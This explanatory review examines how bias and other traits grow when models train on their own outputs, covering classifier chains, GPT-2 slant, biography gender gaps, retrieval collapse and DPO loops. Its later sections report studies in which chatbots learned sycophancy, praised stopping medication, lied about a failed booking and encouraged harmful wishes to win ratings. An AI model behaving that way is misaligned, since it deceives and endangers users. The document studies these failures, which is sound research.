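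Over 40 generations, accuracy fell by 10 to 15 points on both handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers. On the house numbers, the gaps between the groups in error rate and in how often they received the favourable label each grew by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because small errors added up, the error-rate gap on the handwritten digits averaged less than 0.06 when each classifier was compared with its predecessor, but passed 0.2 when later classifiers were compared with the original labels.

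In another experiment, classifiers had to recognise gender in FairFace, a collection of face photographs with roughly equal numbers from seven racial groups. Accuracy fell from 57% to chance (50%) within ten generations. The stand-in labeller, which had trained on real photographs, reached 88%. As with imSitu, most of the loss (31 of the 38 points between 88% and chance) occurred before any classifier had learned from another classifier's labels, probably because of the quality of the generated faces.

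### How the model picks its outputs

Taori and Hashimoto trained GPT-2, a language model released by OpenAI in 2019, to complete sentences from web pages, many of them toxic. They started with 20,000 human completions and added 5,000 examples each round, 4,000 of which were written by the latest model. They restarted training from the original GPT-2 weights every round.

Two versions of the loop differed only in how the model generated text. One used nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from the most likely candidates that together hold 90% of the probability. The other used beam search, which tracks ten promising continuations at a time and returns the most probable one it finds. The researchers counted quotation marks as a rough measure of repetition, because repetitive completions often contained strings of them. After 13 rounds, the average number per text rose from 0.4 to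 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search.

The rise under beam search exceeded the theoretical bound. Taori and Hashimoto say this happened because a language model with beam search is not guaranteed to stay calibrated, so the first model's error can predict the errors of later models poorly.

The results for toxicity were different. An automatic classifier rated 23% of the human completions as toxic, but only 14.5% of the first models' completions. The rate stayed at 14.5% with sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search. Taori and Hashimoto count this fall as amplification because the model moved further from the human data, though most users would presumably prefer less toxic text.

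They then tested their explanation by deliberately overfitting GPT-2, on the theory that a model that has nearly memorised its training data behaves more like a sampler. With five times as many passes through the data, the beam-search loop ended at 0.8 quotation marks per text instead of 5.7. This fits the theory, but overfitting is an unattractive remedy because it made the model worse in other ways. Perplexity on held-out text rose from 32 to 599, and a quarter of the five-word sequences in the output also occurred in the training data, compared with 11% for ordinary beam search and 2% for sampling. Switching to sampling needs less computation and gave a slightly better result. GPT-2 is also a weak model by current standards, and later language-model loops, such as the one by Proskurina and colleagues, measure social bias more directly.

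*How I Met Your Bias* (2025) studies diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step. It reports that changing a trained model's sampling settings can raise or lower its bias without retraining.

### Generated images as training data

In the loops above, models supplied only the labels or, for GPT-2, the ends of sentences. Wyllie and colleagues also built chains of image generators, each trained only on the previous generator's images, and trained a classifier on each generator's output. The images became useless for training classifiers by generation 15 for handwritten digits, by generation 5 for house numbers, and between generations 1 and 5 for two face datasets.

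One of these collections was CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities, 42% of them men. The share of men among the generated faces eventually fell to zero. This is the study's most dramatic result, but it needs some caution because the generators were small variational autoencoders, far from the best image models available even in 2024. The count also relies on a stand-in classifier that was 98% accurate on real faces but may have been much less reliable on badly degraded ones.

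The chains did not always enlarge the majority. Slightly more than half of the real CelebA faces were labelled "attractive", but the generated faces drifted towards "unattractive". The handwritten digits merged into a shape like an 8, which happens to belong to the class of high digits. Wyllie and colleagues defined the favourable class for the digits as the one on which the chain converged, so its dominance is not evidence about privilege.

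They also compared two ways of labelling the generated pictures. In one, each classifier learned from its predecessor's labels, and in the other, the original stand-in labelled every generation. The classifiers that learned from their predecessors were 10 to 20 points more accurate, apparently because they adapted as the pictures changed, but they were also considerably less fair, by 0.6 on the handwritten digits. The classifiers that learned from the stand-in's labels were only trivially fair, because they eventually gave every picture the favourable label, which leaves no gap between groups.

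Adding real images greatly slowed the decline. This may explain why Zhang and colleagues found little amplification, because they kept the original dataset throughout and added generated images from at most three generations. On their coloured digits, accuracy generally rose over ten generations and the average gaps between colours barely changed, even when the colours were uneven at the start. Results for the worst-recognised subgroups were more erratic. VGG-19, a large network, improved on these subgroups when the starting colours were even and got worse when they were uneven, while the smaller AlexNet did the reverse. Each experiment was run three times, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

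Their second dataset, CIFAR-20/100, has 20 broad classes, each with five subclasses that aren't labeled in the training data. The smallest network lost up to 20% of its accuracy over ten generations. But for all the networks that started from random weights, both the average and the largest gap between subclasses narrowed. When the classifiers started from pretrained weights, more of them declined in both accuracy and fairness. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pretraining may make a classifier more vulnerable to the feedback loop. However, the pretrained classifiers also began with higher accuracy, so they had more accuracy to lose.

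The third dataset, Hard ImageNet, contains objects that tend to appear against backgrounds that help identify them. The researchers masked the objects to test how well the classifiers could identify them from the background alone. Over four generations, accuracy tended to fall, but all the classifiers relied less on the background.

Poor image quality may account for some of these reassuring results. On Hard ImageNet, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images (lower is better) rose from 58 to 186 by the third generation. On CIFAR-20/100, it never fell below 210. Zhang and colleagues note that bad images can weaken a bias by adding noise. The experiments are therefore only weak evidence about feedback loops with good generators.

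Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, studied one round of such a loop on a larger scale. They took about 2.8 million captioned images from the web and replaced between 0 and 100% of them with images generated from the same captions by Stable Diffusion. They then trained OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to text, on each mixture and tested it on real images.

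The gap between age groups in how often the model found the right image widened as the share of generated images rose. A similar gender gap narrowed, and the gap between lighter and darker skin tones stayed the same. About half of the comparisons showed no clear trend. Chen and colleagues also trained two captioning models on a smaller dataset and measured how much more their captions revealed about a person's skin tone or gender than human captions did. For skin tone, the score rose from 1.1 to 3.1 in one model but was 2.2 at both ends of the range in the other. The second model's gender score was 3.6 with real images, 7.6 with 20% generated images and 2.2 with 100%, so a study that tried only one mixture could have reported either a large increase or a decrease.

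Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the mixed results. First, the real images were already very unbalanced. In one validation set, 3,166 images showed people with lighter skin and 318 showed people with darker skin, so adding generated images with a similar imbalance would change little. Second, Stable Diffusion often blurred faces in groups, which makes it harder for the next model to learn about gender or age. If the second explanation is right, some of the apparent improvement would disappear with a generator that draws faces clearly.

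The human captions probably helped as well. When a caption mentions a female doctor, the generator has to draw one, and it can add stereotypes only where the caption leaves something open. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) examines a loop without human captions, in which models alternately generate and describe images. Even there, the gender gap in recognising happiness shrank in one dataset and grew in another. Recognition of sports became more accurate, but its gender gap widened.

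### Rebalancing the training batches

Wyllie and colleagues also tried to steer their loops with a resampling method called STAR, which aims for equal numbers of every combination of group and label in each training batch. For a batch of 100 images, it draws 125, takes up to 25 from each of four combinations, and fills any remaining places at random. A combination that makes up 10% of the images would get at least 12 places instead of 10. This correction is modest, but it can build up because the next generation starts from a better balance.

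In the chains of classifiers, STAR reduced unfairness on both sets of digits and on CelebA. In the chains of generators, it usually worked better when the researchers applied it to the generators than to the classifiers, though this sometimes lowered accuracy. Applying it to the classifiers worked better in a test on handwritten digits where half of the training data were real but followed the mix of groups and labels in the last classifier's predictions. In that test, correcting the classifier also rebalanced the real data.

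STAR failed on FairFace. The first generator produced too few faces of people who were not white, and the classifier used to identify race was correct for about 80% of white faces but only about 45% of the others. Resampling can't restore groups that are missing from the generator's output, or reliably select faces whose race is often misclassified. These problems arose even though the original photographs were roughly balanced by race.

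*Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering* (2025) presents another way to select training images, using a diffusion model's internal representations of them. The method is meant to prevent model collapse rather than social bias.

### Why the results differ

The loops differ in several ways at once, but a comparison narrows down the likely causes.

| Experiment | Human data in the training set | Change in bias |
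|---|---|---|
| Dogs, Taori and Hashimoto | 28% or 55% by the end | Share of dogs up 0.8 or 0.3 points in 90 rounds |
| Activities, Taori and Hashimoto | 36% or 60% by the end | Female share up 20 points in the first step, then 7 or 5 in 16 rounds |
| GPT-2 with sampling, Taori and Hashimoto | 39% by the end | Quotation marks from 0.4 to 0.6 |
| GPT-2 with beam search, Taori and Hashimoto | 39% by the end | Quotation marks from 2.5 to 5.7 |
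| House numbers, classifier chain, Wyllie and colleagues | None | Gaps between groups up by about 0.2 in 40 generations |
| Celebrity faces, generator chain, Wyllie and colleagues | None after the first generator | Men from 42% of real faces to 0% of generated ones |
| Coloured digits, Zhang and colleagues | All original data kept | Average gaps almost unchanged in 10 generations |
| Web images, Chen and colleagues | 0% to 100% | Mixed, after a single step |

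The loops without human data did worst, and Wyllie and colleagues confirmed the effect directly by varying the share of synthetic data in training on handwritten digits. But the amount of human data doesn't explain all the differences between loops. The two GPT-2 loops had the same amount, and the activities loop had slightly more than the dogs loop. In both comparisons, the loop that amplified bias more was the one whose first model had already departed further from its training data. The most useful single measurement is therefore the first model's calibration error, which researchers can obtain before they run a loop.

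That error depends on details, such as network depth, that researchers studying feedback may treat as incidental. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) trained diffusion models on a set of handwritten digits that was 90% sixes and 10% nines. The shallowest model roughly reproduced these proportions, while deeper ones tended to exaggerate them. Two sandboxes with the same data and the same share of fresh human data could therefore give different results because one used a deeper network.

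Zhang and colleagues propose a formula for when bias grows. They conjecture that each generation multiplies the model's bias by

A = (1 − γ) × (1 + δ_D + δ_Q(1 − q) + δ_U u).

Here γ is the network's capacity to resist bias, δ_D is the bias in the dataset, q is the quality of the generated images, and u measures how far the generator over-produces common kinds of image. The constants δ_Q and δ_U determine how much q and u matter. Bias grows if A is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. For example, if γ is 0.2, the second bracket has to exceed 1.25 for bias to grow.

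The formula lists reasonable influences, but it does not yet predict anything. Zhang and colleagues proposed it after seeing their results and did not estimate its constants, so it could fit almost any outcome. It also implies that an unbiased model can never become biased, whereas Wyllie and colleagues found that unfairness developed from unbiased data. If δ_Q is positive, as the advice to use better generators suggests, worse images should always increase bias, which conflicts with the observation that they can hide it.

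A forecast based on the measured calibration error does better, because it correctly predicts that the dog classifier is stable and the activity model is not. But it underestimates the growth under beam search, so a loop with a small initial error still needs to be run for several generations before it can be called safe.

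## Language models retrained on their own text

Researchers can measure a classifier's drift by counting its labels, but when a language model writes whole articles, they usually need a second model to score the text for bias. Those scores become less reliable as the text deteriorates. This problem affects the best-known experiment on political slant, which Wang and colleagues ran alongside the statistical simulation in *Bias Amplification*.

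### Political slant in GPT-2

The experiment started with 1,518 news articles that US outlets published between 2012 and 2018, split equally among outlets that the ratings company AllSides classed as left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning. After training GPT-2 on these articles, the researchers cut each article into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, always choosing the most likely token. The continuations became the next training set, and the loop ran for ten generations. The prompts always came from the original articles, so the range of topics stayed the same.

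To measure slant, they trained RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification, on other articles from the same collection. Its macro F1, a standard accuracy measure, was 0.92 out of 1 on held-out articles. But each article is labeled by its outlet's slant, so a neutral report from a right-leaning outlet counts as right-leaning, and the classifier may respond partly to an outlet's style.

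Before GPT-2 was trained on any of these articles, about 47% of its continuations scored as right-leaning and only 5% as left-leaning. Training on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%, and feedback then raised it to a peak of 67.6% in generation 6, after which it levelled off. The centrist share stayed near 35%, so there can have been almost no left-leaning articles at the peak. As in Taori and Hashimoto's activities experiment, the first model already differed a lot from its training data. One third of the human articles were right-leaning, and 20 of the 34 percentage points between that share and the peak were present before any feedback. An early version of the study also tried two other ways of generating text, including beam search, and the slant moved to the right with those too.

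It is less clear how much of this drift a human reader would recognise as political. The generation 4 version of one article about Donald Trump's immigration policy repeatedly calls the president "a man of action", which sounds favourable, but also repeats that his comments "are a complete fabrication". The classifier gave it a 99.5% probability of being right-leaning. By generation 10, the article was mostly the words "the president" repeated, and the classifier still gave it a 58% probability. The classifier's score of 0.92 comes from coherent articles and may not hold for text like this. If a few phrases that the classifier associates with right-leaning outlets survive as the text becomes repetitive, the measured slant will rise even though the text does not express a more consistent political view.

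Wang and colleagues ran one lineage per set-up, and no set-up trained repeatedly on human articles alone. The result is reasonable evidence that GPT-2's output became more lopsided in this loop, but we can't tell how much of the change came from feedback and how much from repeated training.

They also tried three remedies:

- **Overfitting** meant five times as many passes through the data, the remedy that had reduced repetition in Taori and Hashimoto's GPT-2 test. It slowed the drift in early generations but not in later ones, and it made the text worse.
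- **Preservation** meant mixing a random 10% of the human articles into each round of training.
- **Accumulation** meant keeping all earlier training sets.

With either preservation or accumulation, the right-leaning share ended near 42%, lower than in GPT-2 before any training on the articles. The text also deteriorated less.

The published version of the study nevertheless concludes that amplification persists even when model collapse is mitigated. Its main support seems to be a further test in which all the human articles came from centrist outlets. When human articles were preserved in the training data, the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. But a model that keeps training on centrist articles should produce more centrist text, and 88.2% is closer to the human data than 72.9%. The test does show that preserving human data keeps a model's output close to the slant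 of those data, but it is weaker evidence that the loop amplified bias.

Wang and colleagues also looked for separate causes of slant and deterioration inside the model. In the early version, they compared the weights of 9,216 neurons across 66 trained models. The weights of 553 neurons correlated with the right-leaning share, but only one neuron's weight correlated with text quality. In the later version, they found two partly overlapping sets of neurons. These correlations suggest that slant and deterioration have different mechanisms, but they don't show that any of the neurons cause either one. Switching the neurons off and measuring the slant again would be a stronger test.

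### Gender gaps in professional biographies

Proskurina and colleagues tested each model on human-written biographies rather than scoring machine-written text. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, and 27,752 biographies from 28 professions. The model read a biography and chose between the correct profession and one fixed alternative, such as physician for a nurse or paralegal for an attorney, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The bias metric is the root mean square of the equal-opportunity gaps between men and women across the 28 professions.

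The model wrote new biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, it continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography. Those tokens will often contain "he" or "she", so the model can do little to change the number of men and women in each profession. In few-shot generation, the prompt named a profession and gave three human biographies as examples, and the model wrote a complete new one. Proskurina and colleagues combined each method with restarted and continued training, giving four loops of five generations each. They also trained a control model repeatedly on the human biographies.

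Their main claim is that fairness deteriorates before quality does. In the continued loop with seeded generation, most of the fall in the general-knowledge score MMLU came from repeated training, since the control trained only on human text lost about three quarters as much. This comparison still overstates the effect of synthetic text, because the loop had six rounds of training (one on human text and five on its own) and the control had five. The table matches the control and the two continued loops by number of rounds.

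| Rounds of training | Gap, human text only | Gap, seeded loop | Gap, few-shot loop | MMLU, human text only | MMLU, seeded loop | MMLU, few-shot loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (human text for all) | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 12.57 | 15.84 | 16.36 | 40.3 | 42.0 | 40.6 |
| 3 | 11.31 | 15.37 | 18.82 | 38.2 | 39.5 | 38.8 |
| 4 | 12.44 | 15.90 | 15.64 | 36.3 | 35.5 | 29.2 |
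| 5 | 12.57 | 20.37 | 13.93 | 34.6 | 33.8 | 26.9 |
| 6 | not run | 19.38 | 13.45 | not run | 32.1 | 24.6 |

After five rounds, the seeded loop was less than one point behind the control on MMLU, and after two and three rounds it was ahead. Its gender gap was 3 to 8 points wider than the control's throughout. So the gap grew even though the synthetic text could explain hardly any loss of knowledge. This supports the view that bias and quality can change separately, but it doesn't show that the gap is an early warning of collapse, because the seeded loop never collapsed.

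The few-shot loop's results fit the claim better. Its gap widened to 18.82 while its MMLU score was still level with the control's. In the next round, the score fell to 7 points below the control's, and the gap began to narrow.

The narrower gap isn't necessarily an improvement. The model still identified 71.7% of the professions correctly at the end, so it was not guessing at random. But the gap for attorneys fell from 44 points to 0.2 over the last three generations, while the gap for teachers widened from 8 points to 25. A model that answered "attorney" to every question about attorneys and paralegals would also have no gap for attorneys. Reporting the recognition rate for each profession and gender alongside the gap would show whether this happened.

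### Where the wider gap came from

Two professions, attorney and nurse, accounted for about two thirds of the growth in the squared total behind the seeded loop's score. After the final generation, the model recognised male attorneys 49 points more often than female ones, up from 21 points at the start, and female nurses 43 points more often than male ones, up from 9. Since the test offers only one alternative for each profession, the model must have mislabelled female attorneys as paralegals much more often than male ones, and male nurses as physicians much more often than female ones. Both patterns match gender stereotypes. However, if two of the 28 professions dominate the result, the full set provides much less independent evidence than its size suggests.

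The restarted loops give some indication of whether the synthetic text itself became more biased, because every model in them had the same amount of training and only the text differed between generations. With seeded generation, the gap jumped to 17.51 in the first generation and was 17.92 in the fifth. With few-shot generation, it rose from 16.39 to 18.90. Most of the increase came when the models first trained on synthetic text, and later batches added little or nothing in the seeded case.

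This suggests that the late rise in the continued seeded loop came partly from changes that built up in the model's weights. Training a model five times on the first batch of synthetic biographies, without generating new ones, could test that explanation. If its gap also rose to around 19, repeated training on synthetic text would be enough to explain the result without feedback between generations. The restarted loops also give a cleaner estimate of the harm to general knowledge. MMLU scores fell by about 3 points between the first and fifth generations with seeded text and by about 4 with few-shot text.

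Other bias measures are less consistent. CrowS-Pairs uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype, and measures how often the model assigns the stereotypical one a higher probability. In the continued seeded loop, that share rose from 57.8% to 61.3% in the first generation but ended at 55.6%, below its starting point. The score on SoFA, which measures how much the probability of a stereotype depends on the group it mentions, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. The human-only control didn't include this benchmark, so repeated training could have caused some of the increase. On a third measure, the difference between the probabilities the model assigns to men's and women's biographies, the control drifted nearly as far as the loop (from −0.093 to −0.103, compared with −0.106 in the loop).

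### One lineage per loop

Proskurina and colleagues report no repeated lineages and no error bars. All four loops also share one generation zero.

Changes between neighbouring generations give a rough idea of the noise. In the restarted seeded loop, the gap went from 17.40 to 14.15 and then to 18.34, although the training procedure had not changed. Individual professions varied much more. In the continued seeded loop, the gap for physicians was 5 points in the third generation, 44 in the fourth and 12 in the fifth. For fashion models, the fourth-generation model recognised women 21 points more often than men, and the fifth-generation model recognised men 24 points more often than women. With swings this large, the exact path from 13.18 to 19.38 means little.

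The overall direction is more convincing. All 20 models that trained on synthetic biographies had a wider gap than any of the five that trained only on human ones. Those 20 models belong to only four lineages, but chance is unlikely to explain such a complete separation. The experiment can't establish how large the increase would typically be, or whether it would recur with a different generation zero.

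After the first generation of few-shot training, 23 of the 28 professions have exactly the same gap, to two decimal places, in the restarted and continued loops. This would make sense if both loops had the same first model, but their MMLU scores (41.49 and 40.55) and perplexities differ at that point. At least one set of figures may be wrong, so the few-shot comparison of restarted with continued training deserves some caution.

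### How the starting data change the shift

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, ran a far larger set of loops to study why retraining does more damage with some datasets than with others. They repeated their experiments with five random seeds. Each loop began with 8,000 human texts from Twitter, Reddit or Wikipedia. In every generation, the researchers trained a new base model on 4,000 texts from a growing pool, then added its output and some fresh human texts to the pool. They picked the base model at random from four small ones with 1 to 2 billion parameters, so their results depend less on the quirks of a single model than the results of Wang or Proskurina and their colleagues do.

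On one collection of tweets, quality and variety barely changed over 20 generations when models wrote a sixteenth of the new texts. They fell further when that share was an eighth or a quarter, and the losses levelled off once it reached about half. But the same share had different effects on different datasets. One of the two Reddit collections lost both quality and variety, while the other changed little. On Wikipedia, the largest losses occurred at intermediate shares, so adding human data did not always help.

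To find out which properties matter, Kovač and colleagues divided four of the datasets into 800 clusters of texts and ran two loops on each. Models wrote an eighth of the new texts in one loop and a quarter in the other. Clusters with a more varied vocabulary tended to deteriorate more, while those with more varied meanings or better initial writing tended to deteriorate less. Longer texts were associated with a greater loss of quality. These are correlations between clusters that also differ in other ways, so narrowing a dataset's vocabulary wouldn't necessarily protect a model. But they do mean that a sandbox built on Wikipedia is a poor guide to a product that learns from social media.

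Damage also tended to stay within the kind of text where it began. In another 200 loops, each model trained on all three sources and wrote all three kinds of text. Kovač and colleagues tested whether properties of the human texts from one source predicted losses in another. Only 3 of 72 relationships were significant, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level. Within a source, 18 of 36 were significant. A company's model could therefore drift seriously in one kind of text while the average over all its output barely changed.

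Their political experiment is the clearest case here of bias falling. They mixed tweets by US senators in five proportions, from entirely right-wing to entirely left-wing, and had a larger language model, Llama-3.3-70B, rate the slant of the generated tweets. Over the generations, extreme tweets on both sides became rarer and neutral ones more common. When the starting data had an extreme slant in either direction, the output became more moderate. Moderately left-wing data led to output further to the left, and moderately right-wing data led to output slightly on the left.

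Kovač and colleagues describe these results as reduction, amplification and reversal of bias, but a single process could explain all three. Suppose every lineage moves towards a point slightly left of neutral. Extreme starts on either side would become more moderate, starts between neutral and that point would move further left, and starts slightly right of neutral would cross over to the left. Iterated learning predicts this pattern, in which different starting points converge on a value that depends on the learner. The boundaries between the three cases also depend on where the rating model places neutral, and a small error in that placement would turn the reversal into a reduction.

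The same idea might explain why GPT-2 drifted to the right, since before any training on the news articles it produced about nine right-leaning continuations for every left-leaning one. The two experiments differ too much to confirm this. GPT-2 always chose the most likely token and received no fresh human articles, and the slant scores came from different judges. But the experiments show that neither "language models drift to the right" nor "language models drift to the centre" is a good generalisation. Many traits may not drift much. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* found this for most traits when models only imitated earlier models' text.

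### A loop without retraining

A language model's output can also influence its later answers even if its weights don't change. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If someone publishes an article based on a chatbot's answer, the chatbot may find that article the next time someone asks the same question.

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated this loop with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They began with web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited in response to real-world questions such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" In each round, a model answered the question ten times using the available pages. The researchers then had the model expand one or more of the answers into online articles and added those to its sources. They tried three versions:

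- **Replace All:** model-written articles replace every source in each round, for 10 rounds.
- **Replace One:** one original source at a time gives way to a model-written article, for 20 rounds.
- **Search:** the new articles join a pool with the original pages, and a search tool picks the ten most relevant passages, for up to 30 rounds.

Of 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) collapsed, meaning the model gave essentially the same answer every time. In one experiment, the share of answer pairs that were paraphrases of each other rose from 22% to 89%. Answers kept their normal variety in a control without model-written articles, so repeated questioning alone did not cause the collapse.

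This happened quickly in the Twitch example. At first, one streamer appeared in two of ten answers and another in five. After five rounds of Replace One, every streamer appeared either in all ten answers or in none. Random resampling alone would be much slower. If each of the six sources supported one of several answers and all six were redrawn at random every round, about 40% of the original diversity would remain after five rounds. Replace One changes only one source per round, so random resampling alone would preserve even more.

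Something must therefore have made the answers more similar. Druck and Smith found that models cite their own articles more often than the original sources, even after controlling for quality and when the original sources were also written by AI. They interpret this as a preference for the model's own answers and style. Summarising probably also contributes, because each new article draws on several sources at once. It can repeat what most of them agree on and drop the rest, which makes the majority view more dominant, much as a low sampling temperature does.

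The simulations measure a loss of variety more than a shift in a particular direction. When Druck and Smith ran the Twitch question nine times, different streamers remained at the end each time. The faithful tagger's lineages also settled on different tags. Researchers would have to repeat each question many times and average the results to find out whether the loop consistently favours, for example, American streamers or large companies. Druck and Smith ran most questions only once, because a simulation often cost $5 or more. That was a sensible way to estimate how common collapse is across questions, but it provides little evidence about which answers tend to remain.

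The 79.6% is also not an estimate of how often collapse happens on the real web. Replace All and Replace One guarantee that the model retrieves its own articles. In the Search version, those articles compete with the original pages, but the simulation adds no new human articles. Druck and Smith left these out because including them would have required guessing how many appear and how well they rank. New human articles would probably slow the loop if the search tool retrieved them.

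A retrieval loop can develop faster than a retraining loop, because an article can affect answers as soon as the search tool finds it. It should also be easier to reverse, because the model's weights never change. Removing the model's own articles from the search results would return it to the original sources, whereas a retrained model keeps what it learned even after its developer deletes the training data.

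## Loops driven by ratings, judges and synthetic users

A model trained to copy text can at best reproduce it, and in practice loses a little each time, so copying tends to preserve a trait or wear it away unless something in the loop favours it. Preference training uses the difference between two answers. Even a slight bias towards flattery in the judge therefore pushes the model the same way every round, as long as the bias stays the same and the answers still differ in how flattering they are. In the simplest version, whose arithmetic appeared earlier, the next model copies only the winning answers. Methods that also train against the losing answers can go further, because they may make a model more flattering than any answer in its training data.

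### How direct preference optimisation works

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method of this kind. It has four steps:

1. For each prompt, collect two answers and record which one a person or judge chose.
2. Keep a frozen copy of the model, called the reference.
3. Compare how likely each answer is under the model in training and under the reference.
4. Adjust the model's weights so that the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

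For one pair, training minimises

loss = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻) ] ),

where y⁺ is the chosen answer, y⁻ the rejected one, π the probability under the model in training and π_ref the probability under the reference. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how tightly training holds the model to the reference.

The model starts out identical to the reference, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training then makes the chosen answer twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.45 with β at 0.4, but only to 0.63 with β at 0.1. The lower β leaves more loss to reduce, so it lets the model move further from the reference.

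If each generation uses the previous generation's model as its reference, training limits only how far each generation moves from the one before, and many small steps can add up to a large departure from the original model.

### Seven implanted traits

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* compares copying with preference training. ("Idempotent" means repeating an operation changes nothing further.) Researchers at the University of Chicago first trained models on a small set of examples showing one of seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious faith in luck, hopelessness, sycophancy (flattering the user), misanthropy, pessimism about NVIDIA shares, and "misalignment", here meaning bad advice such as putting an entire bonus into one start-up. They then ran three kinds of loop, using models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families.

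| Method | What each generation learns from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Its predecessor's answers to people asking for advice | Traits mostly persisted or faded |
| Synthetic document fine-tuning | Its predecessor's free-form documents | Traits grew in 12 of 270 runs |
| DPO | Pairs in which the latest model's answer beats the original model's | Traits grew reliably with continued training, but mostly not with restarts |

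For each trait, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the answers to 12 questions from 1 to 100. With so few questions, two answers switching from one end of the scale to the other are enough to cross the 15-point threshold for amplification. The researchers applied this threshold from the fourth generation onwards.

In the fine-tuning loops, small changes in the amount of data determined whether a trait grew or faded. Faith in luck grew when the starting set had 24 examples and each generation learned from 30 or 40 answers. With 26 starting examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth generation. Larger samples made traits more stable. With 250 or 1,000 answers per generation, the bliss score stayed about level, and in some runs the trait lasted for 20 generations without growing.

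Chance may explain part of this pattern. Suppose half of a model's answers fully show a trait and half don't show it at all. If each generation learns from 30 answers, resampling alone spreads the lineages by about 18 points after four generations, so a 15-point rise would not be unusual. With 1,000 answers, the spread is about 3 points. In the document loops, the clearest cases of traits growing also used 30 documents per generation, and with 50 the traits held steady or faded.

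The researchers reran cases that had amplified, changing only the random seeds for the later generations. Faith in luck grew in 0 of 10 reruns of one case, and sycophancy grew in 5 of 10 reruns of another. Of the 43 successful reruns mentioned earlier, 36 were for hopelessness, out of 60 attempts, and 7 were for all the other traits combined, out of 110. A lower rate in the reruns was expected because the researchers had picked cases that had already amplified.

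Only one of the 170 reruns with a retrained starting model succeeded, which probably makes the loop look more fragile than it is. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 starting examples moved the model from the 5% level of the trait to the 40% level, and two more examples took it past 80%. With the trait this sensitive to a few examples, a retrained model often didn't show it at all, so the loop had nothing to amplify.

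These results fit the theory of iterated learning rather well. The theory predicts that a chain of learners will drift towards its built-in expectations. Most of the copying loops restarted from the original model, which had no particular leaning towards mysticism or gloom, so an implanted trait should fade, while tendencies the original model already has should grow. *Iterative Finetuning* did not set out to measure those existing tendencies, but *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) looks at habits such as favouring frequent words and simple patterns in models fine-tuned on their own text. According to that paper, a sample of 50,000 passages per generation slows the amplification of such biases but does not eliminate it.

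### Why continued preference training was different

For the DPO loops, the researchers used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Each of the 100 pairs in the first round had an example of the trait as the chosen answer and the original model's answer as the rejected one. In later rounds, the latest model supplied the chosen answers, and no judge compared them with the rejected ones.

Bliss and faith in luck rose strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment very little. Faith in luck grew in every run with 80 or more pairs per round, across values of β from 0.025 to 0.4. Scores in the first rounds were close to the original model's, so a developer who tested an early generation would have found nothing unusual. Faith in luck also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two generations back instead of the original. A small difference between successive models was enough to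 keep the trait growing, even when the difference was too small to show up in the trait score.

Restarting helped except when a constant learning rate was combined with a large set of pairs, and even then the scores stopped rising after the second round. Continued training alone does not seem to cause the growth. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* reports that continued supervised fine-tuning did not reproduce the growth seen with DPO, and that continued training on documents produced no significant amplification.

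However, a restart both resets the weights and makes the original model the reference again. To separate these effects, another arm could continue from the latest weights while keeping the original model as the reference. If the trait stopped growing in that arm, a company could keep updating a deployed model and control this kind of drift by not changing the reference. If the trait kept growing, the company would need to limit how many rounds build on each other, as the researchers recommend.

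They also describe a trade-off between amplification and coherence, which they call a natural deterrent. One model trained to express a belief in luck eventually answered in strings of emojis. Amplifying hopelessness led to repeated apologies. With DPO, the coherence score dropped less, but sentences became very short by the fourth generation. The variety of likely next words at first rose along with the trait, which suggests that the model was not just repeating one phrase. It fell sharply only in the runs that became incoherent.

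This deterrent is weakest for sycophancy, the trait that users are most likely to reward. When the fine-tuning loops amplified sycophancy, the models' answers became formulaic but stayed fluent. A check for broken text would miss the answers in which the models praised people for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

The experiments used small datasets, single questions without follow-ups, and two model families. The researchers found little sign that ten or a hundred times more examples would change the fine-tuning results, but they warn that this may not hold for large-scale pretraining. The judge's scale for the NVIDIA trait measured general caution instead of opinions about the company, so a rise could mean that the model had become more cautious about everything.

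### Simulated users who give a thumbs up

In a more realistic loop, users' reactions determine which answers training favors. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the latest chatbot talked to the users, a language model supplied their ratings, and the researchers trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations. They used a method related to DPO that needs only a rating for each conversation, not a comparison between two answers. The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already undergone safety training.

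| Conversation | What earned a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To lie about the booking, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | To leave out the drawbacks |
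| Politics | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed it.

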